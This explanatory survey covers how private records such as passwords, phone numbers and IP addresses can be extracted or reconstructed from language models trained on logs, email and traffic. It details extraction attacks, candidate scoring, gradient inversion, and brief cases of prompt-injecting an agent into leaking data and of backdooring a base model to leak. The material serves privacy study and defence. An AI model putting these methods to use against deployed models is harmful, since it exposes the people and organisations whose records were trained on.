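# Memorisation and model inversion in language models trained on security logs, emails and network traffic

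## What records are these models trained on, and who might try to recover them?

Companies and public bodies now train language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to text, on their own computer logs, staff email and network traffic. They want the models to learn general patterns, such as what a normal login looks like. But a model can also retain parts of particular records, perhaps a password or an employee's phone number, and someone with access to the model can sometimes recover them. The risk depends on how the model is trained, what the records contain and who can access the finished model.

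### How training works

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Different tokenizers can cut the same machine-written record differently. *SecEncoder* (Bulut, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Microsoft trained on security logs, and compares how several tokenizers cut one log line ending in the number 4867. The tokenizer of BERT, an older model trained on ordinary prose, splits the number into 48, 6 and 7. The GPT-4 tokenizer splits it into 486 and 7. Microsoft's own tokenizer, which was built from logs, keeps 4867 whole.

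Most current models produce text by next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights so as to reduce a quantity called the loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really did come next:

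loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A correct token adds 0.69 to the summed loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula does not distinguish useful patterns from private values, so if a record ends in a password, the loss falls when the model gives that password a higher probability.

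SecEncoder is trained to predict hidden tokens in a log line from the text on both sides. Bulut and colleagues never hid delimiters such as quotation marks, because they wanted training to focus on the content of the logs. That is sensible for accuracy, but it also means the model is trained to predict usernames and network addresses, which are part of that content.

Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining starts from scratch on a very large body of text, most of it public. Fine-tuning then continues on a smaller, specialised dataset, and Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, point out that this data is more likely to include material never intended for the public. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains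 a small addition to them, called an adapter. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, up to a scaling factor, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds about 131,000. An adapter is therefore small enough to send to a customer, who attaches it to a copy of the original model.

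### What the records contain

The three records below are invented. The first is a log line from a backup server:

```
2026-11-03T02:14:07Z backup03.corp.example jobd[4127]: user=h.bakker src=203.0.113.58
agent=BackupTool/4.2.1 cmd="dbcopy --host hr-db01 --user svc_backup --pass Tulip-7719"
```

The second is an email:

```
From: Hanna Bakker <h.bakker@corp.example>
To: Joe Tilley <joe@supplier.example>
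Subject: Server room visit, Thursday

Joe, the code for the side door is 4471. I'm at the hospital until noon,
so ring my mobile, 555-0142, if backup03 is still down.
```

The third is a summary of the headers of one network packet. Headers are the delivery information that travels in front of a packet's contents:

```
11:42:09.318  00:00:5e:00:53:1f > 00:00:5e:00:53:a2
IPv4  10.20.4.17:51844 > 198.51.100.23:443  TCP  ttl 128  length 517
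```

| | Log line | Email | Packet header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | h.bakker | Hanna Bakker, Joe Tilley | none |
| Addresses | one IP address | two email addresses, a phone number | two IP addresses and two MAC addresses (hardware numbers of network cards) |
| Credentials | the password Tulip-7719 | the door code 4471 | none |
| Internal hostnames (machine names) | backup03, hr-db01 | backup03 | none, though 10.20.4.17 points to one internal machine |
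| Software versions | BackupTool 4.2.1 | none | a "ttl" of 128, the usual Windows setting |
| Who communicates with whom | a backup server with the personnel database | an employee with a supplier | an internal machine with an outside server |

Many of these values are identifiers, which point to a person, a device or a system. Some look harmless on their own, but an intruder can use a version number to look up which known flaws apply, and can map the internal network from enough hostnames and addresses. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) uses vulnerability-scan records that are full of such details. Encryption hides what a packet carries, but an observer can still read the addresses at both ends.

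Email is the hardest of the three record types to remove personal information from. A program can find a phone number by its format, but it can't find a mention of Hanna Bakker's hospital visit that way, and different people might describe the visit in quite different words.

Logs are more regular, because programs write them by filling gaps in fixed sentences. *LibreLog* (Ma, Kim and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a line reporting that a web server was "bound to port 62267". The words stay the same from line to line and only the port changes. Log parsing turns raw lines into templates with marked gaps, and a model doing it needs the fixed words far more than the values. Other jobs depend on the values, since an analyst has to know which server holds the payroll.

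### Why organisations train on them

Much of the demand for these models comes from alert triage, which means sorting security warnings into real threats and false alarms. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed as break-ins. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* that an analyst takes about an hour to review one alert. Their team at the security company CrowdStrike fine-tuned a model of 30 billion weights on 388,336 analyst-labelled alerts from an eight-week period. A record could include the command line, file name and file path of the program that triggered the alert, and the same details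 for the program that launched it and the program that launched that one. The finished system classified 82.6% of the test alerts correctly, and the fine-tuned model did better than leading general-purpose models. Results like these give companies a strong commercial reason to train on real records.

A model can also be given local knowledge without being trained on it. *REFINE* (2026), from Baidu and East China Normal University, explains that triage depends on which machines matter most, how the business runs and how analysts decided earlier cases, all of which change quickly. Its system puts that knowledge into judgement rules and tool instructions, and revises them as analysts give feedback.

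Some organisations also want to keep their records away from outside companies. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) argues that rules on privacy and data location can prevent regulated bodies from using cloud-hosted models. Ma and colleagues ran an open model, Llama 3, on local machines for the same reason. Running a model locally avoids sending records to an outside company, but a model trained on those records may still retain some of them.

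SecEncoder shows how large a training set of logs can be. Bulut and colleagues started with a terabyte of logs, some public and some from Microsoft's own telemetry, with no customer data. Removing duplicates left about 77 billion tokens. They used the same model for several tasks, including searching logs, spotting anomalies and sorting incidents. In a test on 364 real incidents, they found that it would cut analysts' caseload by 53.6%.

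Training on email can teach a model to write as people do at work. Google trained Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence, on about 8 billion English messages. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Gmail Smart Compose* that it saved users from typing more than a billion characters a week. Before training, they replaced personal names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholder tokens.

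Companies now buy and sell workplace messages. In November 2026 a bankruptcy judge allowed Google to pay $10 million for the data of the defunct Spirit Airlines, which Google intends to use to train AI models. The data includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages. The flight attendants' union dropped its objection after Google agreed to leave out medical and disciplinary records, remove identifying details and let an independent assessor review the result (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). A bill in Washington state would go further and prohibit the sale of workplace records even after de-identification (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*).

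Models trained on network traffic are usually meant to classify it, for example to tell an attack from ordinary browsing. *TrafficLLM* (2025) adapts general language models to classify and generate traffic.

Some models are used to generate synthetic records, because security teams need examples of attacks to test their alarms, and real examples are scarce and sensitive. Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026) recommends synthetic logs partly because they let customers simulate attacks without exposing sensitive data. Whether synthetic logs protect that data depends on how the generator was built. NVIDIA's *Building Cyber Language Models to Unlock New Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes generators trained from scratch on raw company logs, and such a generator could reproduce pieces of those logs. *Quantifying the Privacy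 Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025) examines the same risk for network traffic.

### Who might try to recover them

Memorisation here means a model's retention of specific training records, beyond the general patterns it could have learned without them. For example, a model that completes "--user svc_backup --pass" with "Tulip-7719" has memorised a record, whereas one that gives port 443 a high probability in web traffic has learned a convention that holds everywhere.

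Extraction means recovering training text, or a value within it, from a model's outputs or probabilities. Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record but can still learn something new about it. For example, if a company trained a model only on logs from hacked machines, then a machine whose logs were in the training data had been hacked. Model inversion means reconstructing training data or hidden inputs from a model or from what it computes, such as scores, gradients or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a piece of text).

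An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Smith and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can only send queries and collect the outputs, from white-box access, where the attacker can also read the weights and gradients. Some black-box interfaces return only text, while others also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token. An attacker can use these to measure how likely the model is to produce a particular string.

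An employee who queries a shared company model usually has the weakest technical access and may see only the text it produces. But they know how the firm names its servers, who works in which department and how the log lines begin, which helps them write prompts that the model would complete with memorised records. If the firm trained the model on the personnel department's mail, staff who have no access to that mailbox can still query the model.

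A customer who receives an adapter is better placed to recover training records. Kapelinski and Kreutz study incident-response teams that give LoRA adapters to the organisations they serve. They assume that a recipient can submit any text and read the log-probability of every token, because the standard software for running models provides both. They exclude attacks that use gradients. This slightly understates the threat, since a recipient who runs the adapter on a local copy of an open model has the weights on disk and could compute gradients too.

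Insiders and thieves who have a model's weights have white-box access to it, as does anyone who downloads a model its owner has published. They can test millions of candidate passwords against the model offline, and the owner won't notice because those queries don't appear in any log the owner can see.

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each computes an update to the weights from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. Smith and colleagues count this as a realistic white-box setting, because every participant and the server can observe the model's parameters. In the simplest version, the server also receives each organisation's update separately, and each update reflects only that organisation's records.

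### Leaks that do not come from the weights

An AI system can reveal private information to a stranger even if the model has memorised nothing. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish the leakage of training data from several other kinds of exposure, two of which are easy to confuse with it.

One risk concerns the prompts that a provider keeps. In autumn 2025, staff at the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven uploaded documents about residents and employees, including youth-care files, to ChatGPT and other public AI sites. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) cites Dutch press reports that the total exceeded 1,000 documents in a single month, and that OpenAI had not confirmed the council's request to delete them. Uploading the files gave another company copies of them, whether or not anyone ever trained on them. Stored prompts can also leak from the provider.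 Mireshghallah and Li recount that in January 2025 researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. Employers keep copies as well. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Microsoft stores the prompts that staff type into its Copilot assistant, and the answers, in a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search.

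A model can also reveal private information from its context, the text it receives along with a question. Many workplace systems search a store of documents and paste the relevant passages into the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the answer then repeats a salary from one of those passages, the model has copied it from the context and need not have memorised it in training. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which a malicious user tricked an AI agent with access to a company's database into reading private data and writing it into a support ticket that the user could see.

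An investigator can roughly tell whether a private value came from the context or the weights by asking the same question in a fresh session with no documents attached. If the value still appears, it came from the weights or from a lucky guess. The repair depends on the source, because deleting a file from the document store stops the system from retrieving it again, but deleting a training file does not change a model that has already learned from it.

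Mireshghallah and Li think researchers worry too much about memorisation, especially the verbatim recall of pretraining text. In their survey of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, 48.4% dealt with the leakage of training data and only 2.0% with leaks through agents and their context. But they make an exception for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller, the model is trained on them for more passes, and the examples come last in training. A company's own alerts and emails often enter a model during fine-tuning.

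Prompts can also become training data. Mireshghallah and Li reported in September 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, while business customers had stronger protection. An engineer who pastes a log line into a personal account may therefore expose it first in the provider's stored records and later in the weights of a new model.

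## How can training records be extracted by querying a model?

An attacker who can only query a model has four main ways to extract training records. They differ in what the attacker must know beforehand and in whether they need log-probabilities or only text from the interface.

| Method | What the attacker must know | What the interface must return |
|---|---|---|
| Generate text and rank it | nothing about the records, though typical openings help | text and log-probabilities |
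| Continue a known opening | the text that comes just before the secret | text |
| Ask for a linked value | a name or field label, and preferably part of the record | text, with log-probabilities to rank the answers |
| Score every candidate | the text before the gap and a list of possible values | log-probabilities |

### Generate text and rank it

An attacker who knows nothing about the records can generate a large amount of text with the model and search it for memorised passages. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on public web pages. They generated 200,000 passages in each of three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness over the first 20 tokens, and from five- to ten-token snippets of other web pages.

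The hard part is telling memorised passages from the rest of the output. Carlini and colleagues first sorted GPT-2's output by perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss per token), so that the most predictable text came first. This worked badly because common text, such as a standard software licence or the same phrase repeated over and over, is also predictable. Of the 100 passages they inspected from the empty-prompt set, only 9 contained memorised text.

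They got much better results by comparing GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text should be. One such measure was the text's compressed size under zlib, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text greatly but can barely compress a random serial number. If GPT-2 predicts a serial number easily and zlib can't compress it, the number was probably in GPT-2's training data. A smaller version of GPT-2 also worked as the second measure, because small models memorise less.

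The team generated text in three ways, ranked it in six, and inspected 1,800 passages. Web searches and OpenAI's check against the training data confirmed 604 distinct memorised examples. The best combination was generating text from web snippets and ranking it with zlib, for which 67 of the 100 passages inspected were memorised. Log files and error reports made up 79 of the 604 examples, the largest category after news, and 16 examples contained private individuals' contact details.

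An attacker can't use a web search to check the output of a company's private model, so they have to rely mostly on the ranking. Some values are still easy to test directly. For example, an attacker can test a password by trying to log in to the account.

### Continue a known opening

An attacker who knows how a training record begins can prompt the model with that opening, and the model can supply the rest, such as the password at the end of a backup server's log line.

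Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect what a model reproduces. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the digits "3.14159" and always took its most likely next token, it continued π correctly for 25 digits. When they put "pi is" in front, it got 799. They also found 273 memorised examples by prompting with short web snippets. GPT-2 reproduced none of these reliably from the same snippet, but it reproduced nearly all of them when the prompt included everything that preceded the memorised passage. A failed attempt with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has retained nothing.

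The same study tested openings as prompts for machine-written text. One web page in GPT-2's training data contained a long list of links in a fixed format, some repeated many times. The team prompted GPT-2 with the part that all the links shared and generated 10,000 continuations. The largest version produced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page, and the smallest produced none. When the prompt also included the next six random characters of each link, the smaller models produced several more. Extraction also rises steeply with repetition in fine-tuned models, but *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the number of repetitions at which the rise begins varies considerably between models and training runs.

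Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, that email headers and the beginnings of documents are especially good at eliciting memorised text. Structured openings like these are also easy for an insider to reconstruct.

### Ask for a linked value

Sometimes the attacker has a name or a field label but not the surrounding text. They can prompt the model with "Hanna Bakker" and "mobile", for instance, and see which number follows.

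Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, tested this kind of extraction on booking assistants. They used a LoRA adapter to fine-tune Llama 2 (7 billion weights) on 8,438 conversations, training it to summarise each one as a structured record with labelled fields such as restaurant name, time and phone number. The attackers could read the model's probabilities but had no access to the conversations.

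When prompted with only the label that opens a record, the assistant tended to produce an empty or very common record. The team therefore had ChatGPT pose as a customer and question the assistant to work out which field names it used, then restricted generation to those names. They also changed the ranking to stop it favouring generic records.

When the attackers had no part of a record, at best 67% of the top-ranked values and 26% of the top-ranked whole records were in the training data. When they supplied part of a real record, the best results rose to 100% for values and more than 70% for whole records. The figures for values overstate the privacy risk, because a value counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training data, even in someone else's booking. The figures for whole records are better evidence that an attacker could connect a person with their travel plans. But the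 partial records came from the training data itself, so the higher figures apply to an attacker who already holds an accurate fragment, for example from a debugging log.

### Score every candidate

When a missing value has only a limited number of possibilities, the attacker can put each one into the gap and check the probability the model assigns to it, rather than wait for the model to generate the value.

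Suppose an attacker wants the internal IP address of hr-db01, the personnel database server. They know that the address appears in the company's logs between "host=hr-db01 ip=" and a space. They also know that it begins with 10.20.4, because the addresses of all servers in the same office do. An IPv4 address consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, called octets, so only the last octet is unknown and 256 candidates remain.

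The attacker takes the known text, ending in "10.20.4.", and adds each number from 0 to 255 in turn, followed by the space. The space matters because "1" is also the beginning of "17" and "173". If the tokenizer cuts numbers into single digits, the score for 17 is

log P(1) + log P(7 | 1) + log P(space | 17)

where every probability also depends on the known text in front. If the three log-probabilities are −0.60, −0.45 and −0.15, the score is −1.20, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.30. The attacker repeats this for the other 255 numbers and sorts the results.

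A high score alone can mislead, because some addresses are common everywhere. Routers often have an address ending in 1, for example. An attacker who also has the original model can correct for this by scoring the same candidates before and after fine-tuning. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Continuation | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 75 times higher |
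| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | slightly lower |
| The other 254 candidates together | 0.606 | 0.33 | lower |
| Anything else | 0.30 | 0.30 | none |

The fine-tuned model assigns 17 a share of 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%, of the probability on the 256 valid candidates. A blind guess would be right 0.4% of the time. The 43% is not the chance that the address is correct, but the jump from 0.004 strongly suggests that the fine-tuning data contained it. The adapter recipients whom Kapelinski and Kreutz describe could easily make this comparison because they have both the original model and the adapter.

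Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a model can compute the probability of a known string in a single pass, without generating anything. The whole search therefore takes at most 256 passes. If the tokenizer represents each number of up to three digits as one token, one pass can give the probabilities of all 256 candidates.

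A fixed record format lets the attacker know exactly what text comes before and after a value, and it limits what the value can be. A four-digit door code has 10,000 possibilities. An IPv4 address has about 16.8 million if the attacker knows only the first octet. Testing that many is feasible on a local copy of the model but conspicuous on a company server. A password is harder to guess, unless the attacker knows a pattern such as a flower followed by four digits. Free text, such as a description of a hospital visit, can be worded in too many ways to list.

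Some candidate will always come first in a ranking, even if the model never saw the record. Exposure, a standard measure of memorisation, uses the same kind of ranking with planted secrets, so the tester knows the right answer. Short values also match by luck more often than long ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that one model reproduced ten-token endings from Wikipedia passages it had never seen about 24% as often as endings from passages in its training data.

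### Decoding settings and repeated attempts

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Sampling picks a token at random, weighted by probability, often from only the 40 most likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Greedy decoding can miss text that a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave an early Llama model the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so a test that required an exact match would have recorded no extraction. Under sampling, however, the exact continuation had a probability of 0.143, which means the model would produce it about once in seven attempts.

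If p is the probability of producing a secret on one attempt, the chance of missing it in all of M independent attempts is (1 − p)ᴹ. To keep that chance below δ, the attacker needs

M ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, which corresponds to a 95% chance of at least one success, the *Gatsby* passage takes 20 attempts, a secret with p = 0.01 takes about 300, and one with p = 0.001 takes about 3,000. An attacker whose interface allows thousands of queries an hour could make enough attempts for all three. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and ranking can again help with this.

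*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that most earlier evaluations used greedy decoding or a single query, which may not reflect how people use deployed models. Xiong and colleagues cite work in which randomised decoding nearly doubled the risk of leakage.

Attackers can also vary the prompt and the model. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, prompted Pythia, a family of open models, with text from its training data and tried to recover the next 50 tokens. Longer prompts recovered more on average, but some passages could be recovered only with shorter ones. Querying saved copies of one model from different stages of training raised extraction by up to half, and combining several kinds of variation roughly doubled it. These attacks used the real text before each passage, so the results are limited evidence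 about attackers who have none of the training text. They do suggest that a company that retrains its model every month on overlapping logs should withdraw the old versions.

### Extraction from commercial chat models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, applied blind generation on a much larger scale. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and searched the models' published training data for exact copies at least 50 tokens long. Each model yielded between several hundred thousand and several million distinct copied strings. The number kept rising with more queries, and one model with 6 billion parameters yielded over 30 million when it generated 500 times as much output.

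ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, at first looked far safer, with only 0.02% of its output tokens belonging to copied passages. The team then found an unusual repetitive request that made the model stop responding conversationally and emit training text about 150 times as often. They spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct examples, which they verified against nine terabytes of public web text. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found memorised ones in 16.9%.

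Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack worked only on that model, so the more lasting result comes from a follow-up test. They took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already revealed and prompted it with the text before the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them, while a closely related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. The chat training had evidently hidden the memorised text without removing it. A company that tests only its finished assistant, with ordinary questions, could easily miss memorised text that remains in the weights.

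Four later commercial models also reproduced long, near-verbatim passages of the first Harry Potter novel, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes. The longest unbroken passage was 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. A famous novel appears on the web many times, so these figures don't predict how often a model would reproduce a log line that appeared twice in its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that further fine-tuning can also lead a model to reproduce text it had previously memorised.

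### Pushing a model into uncertainty

Why would a strange prompt make a model recite its training data? Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal in the model's entropy, which measures how undecided it is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here the sum runs over every possible next token. If 256 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 8 bits, and if one token were certain, it would be zero. Ko and colleagues tested the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with 500 repetitive prompts like those used on ChatGPT. Entropy stayed high for a sustained stretch before the model broke off and output memorised text. When it broke off into nonsense, the rise in entropy was usually smaller or shorter.

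They then searched for inputs that would keep entropy high. With these inputs, 22.2% of Llama 2's responses contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from public training collections. The rate was 10.8% with random tokens and only 0.2% with the repetitive prompts. OLMo, a smaller model with 7 billion weights, had a rate of 6.0%. For three chat models, they first had to weaken the safety training by fine-tuning the models on questions with mismatched answers, and exact extraction still reached only 2.8% to 6.0%.

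This is consistent with the approach of Carlini and colleagues, who looked for text that the model was unusually sure of, because the model is uncertain just before it starts a memorised passage and confident once it is reproducing it. Carlini and colleagues used a similar idea when they added randomness to the first 20 tokens and then reduced it.

The better results from high-entropy inputs support a link between uncertainty and extraction, although Ko and colleagues don't claim that uncertainty alone is enough to cause extraction. Their search needs the model's gradients, so it suits someone who has the weights rather than an employee using a chat window. The attacker can't target a particular person or server, because they don't choose which passage the model outputs.

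An attacker can make extraction easier by tampering with a model before a company fine-tunes it. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) altered a base model so that it leaked more of the private data later used to fine-tune it, while still performing normally.

### Filling gaps from both sides

Diffusion language models generate text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over many steps, in any order, using the text on both sides of each blank. An attacker can therefore use the text after a secret as well as the text before it.

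Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested extraction by infilling on two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. They fine-tuned each on 10,000 messages from the Enron archive, a public collection of the failed energy company's staff email, making five passes through the data so that there would be some memorisation to measure. Their attacker has a redacted copy of the training emails, perhaps from a court release, and asks the model to fill in the blacked-out parts.

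LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the missing email addresses exactly, and 28.9% of the phone numbers. Before fine-tuning, it recovered 1.4% and 0.3%, so lucky guesses can't explain the result. Dream recovered 10.8% of the addresses and 35.8% of the phone numbers. LLaDA recovered 16.3% of the addresses and Dream 2.9% when given only the text before each one. Redacting the released copy of the records gives little protection if the model learned from the originals.

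Diffusion language models do not necessarily leak more training data than ordinary ones. Llama 2, fine-tuned on the same emails, recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. It can't use the text after the gap when it generates an address, but an attacker can sample 16 candidates, append that text to each, and keep the version to which the model assigns the highest probability. This raised recovery by 14 percentage points, to just under 50%.

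Decoding settings also affected leakage. LLaDA leaked more when it filled the blanks over many small steps than when it filled many at once to save time. With one attempt at each blank, greedy decoding usually recovered the most. Random sampling probably helps mainly an attacker who can make repeated attempts.

It is unclear whether the same attack would work on Microsoft's SecEncoder, which also learned by filling gaps. Wang and Asokan note that of the earlier attempts to recover personal details from BERT, which learned in a similar way, none reliably succeeded.

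## What is model inversion, and what can be reconstructed from gradients, embeddings or model updates?

Model inversion reconstructs data from the numbers a model computes, so an attacker doesn't always need the model to write out its training text. Some of these attacks recover training records, while others recover only inputs to the model, which may never have been training data.

### Where the term comes from

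*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "model inversion" in a study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose depends partly on a patient's genes. The study's model predicted the dose from two genes and details such as age, height and race. The attacker knew a patient's real dose and some of these details, and tried to infer which variant of a gene the patient carried.

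The attack ran the model with each possible variant. It weighted each variant by how common it was in the population and how close its predicted dose came to the real one, then chose the variant with the most weight. This was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than guessing from the population frequencies alone.

An attacker can try every value of a gene with three possible combinations, but can't try every combination of pixels in a photograph. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) introduced another method for face-recognition models. The attacker had a person's name and a model that returned a confidence score for each name, and adjusted an image step by step to raise the score for that name. For the simplest of three models, workers who saw the resulting image picked the right person out of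 a line-up more than 80% of the time, and the most skilled workers came close to 95%. The other two models gave worse images. *The Secret Revealer*, which introduced a stronger method for deep neural networks, describes earlier attempts to invert neural networks as unconvincing.

### A regularity or a record?

The warfarin attack works because the gene affects the dose in everyone who carries it. A researcher could learn that relationship from other patients and make the same guess about someone who was never in the study. Many privacy researchers would say such a guess reveals a fact about medicine and leaks nothing from the patient's record. Experts on differential privacy and cryptography defended this principle during a dispute over the 2020 US census, in a response titled *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

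To tell whether an attack's output came from a particular record, researchers can train a second model on the same data without that record and run the same attack on both models. Suppose an attack on a company's model produces the address h.bakker@corp.example. A model trained without Hanna Bakker's emails might well produce it too, because the company builds every address the same way. Her mobile number follows no such pattern, so if the attack recovers it only from the model trained on her emails, the number came from those emails.

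The tester has to remove every record that contains the number, because a copy left in a colleague's reply would let both models reveal it. Training is also partly random, so comparing several models of each kind is safer.

Retraining a large model this way takes a lot of compute. A check that needs less compares the attack's success on people in the training data with its success on similar people outside it. The warfarin attack was 4% more accurate for patients in the training data. This leak is real but small compared with the 22-point gain over guessing, most of which must have come from the biology. The 2015 study found a larger difference for decision trees built from lifestyle surveys. The attack inferred sensitive answers, such as whether a respondent had cheated on a partner, with no false positives for people known to be in the training data, but it was much less precise for everyone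 else.

A pattern in a company's logs can be a secret. An intruder would like to know how the company names its database servers, and a model could reveal the naming scheme even if the company removed any single log line before training. A model trained only on other companies' logs would not reveal it. To test whether a model leaks such internal conventions, it should therefore be compared with a model trained without any of the company's records, whereas a test for a leaked password only needs to exclude the records that contain the password.

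### Inversion attacks on text

With text, the attacker can start from several kinds of numbers, and a security team would encounter each in a different place.

| What the attacker holds | What the attacker can recover | What else the attacker needs | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| One participant's gradient | Training records from that batch | The weights of the shared model | Joint training by several organisations |
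| Embeddings | The text behind them, whether or not a model trained on it | Usually queries to the embedding model, or matching pairs of texts and embeddings | A vector store of log lines or incident tickets |
| Hidden states (a model's intermediate results) | The prompt | The model's weights, for the simplest attack | A model that runs partly on someone else's machines |
| Two versions of a model | Records added between the versions | Log-probabilities from both | Regular retraining, or an adapter sent to customers |

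### Why a gradient can contain its input

Gradient inversion searches for the inputs that would produce the gradient a participant shared. The first attacks, from 2019, started with a made-up input and adjusted it until its gradient matched the shared one. This worked well for images, whose pixel values can be adjusted gradually, but text consists of discrete tokens, which can't. More recent attacks exploit the algebra of a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights.

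Take a layer with two outputs, and let its input be the embedding of a single token. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this one has three: (2, −1, 3). Suppose that the loss would rise by 0.5 for each unit of increase in the first output and fall by 0.2 for each unit of increase in the second. The gradient for the weights multiplies every number in the input by each of these two rates:

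| Input | Gradient, output 1 | Gradient, output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

Each gradient column is the input multiplied by a single number. The operator of a server that receives the gradient doesn't know these two numbers, but can see that both columns are multiples of (2, −1, 3). The operator also has the model's table of token embeddings, and can look up which token's embedding lies along that direction.

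When a batch has more than one token, the tokens' gradients add up. If a second token has the embedding (1, 0, 1) and the rates 0.1 and 0.4, the columns become (1.1, −0.5, 1.6) and (0, 0.2, −0.2). Neither column matches a token any more, but both columns and both embeddings lie in the plane where the third number equals the first minus the second. The server can check every token in the vocabulary against that rule. A token with the embedding (1, 2, 0) fails, so it wasn't in the batch.

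For a batch of T tokens, with their embeddings stacked as the rows of a matrix X and the layer's outputs as the rows of Y, the general formula is

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ (∂L/∂Y)

where L is the loss and W the weight matrix. The check works as long as T is smaller than the number of values in each embedding and the layer has enough outputs. With more tokens than that, the columns can fill the whole space, and every token in the vocabulary passes.

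### How much gradient inversion recovers

*DAGER* (2024) turns this check into a full attack. It uses the gradient of the model's first attention layer to identify which tokens were in the batch, and the gradient of the second to work out how those tokens form sequences. In a model that predicts the next token, the second layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attack can rebuild a sentence one token at a time. The server follows the training rules and only studies the gradients it receives.

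DAGER measured recovery mainly with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap between recovered and original words from 0 to 100. On Llama 2 (7 billion weights), whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, it scored between 98.2 and 99.7 on batches of 128 short sentences. On the smallest GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, the score on film-review sentences fell from 98.0 with a batch of 32 to 2.8 with a batch of 64. A larger model can therefore expose more of each batch because its embeddings are longer.

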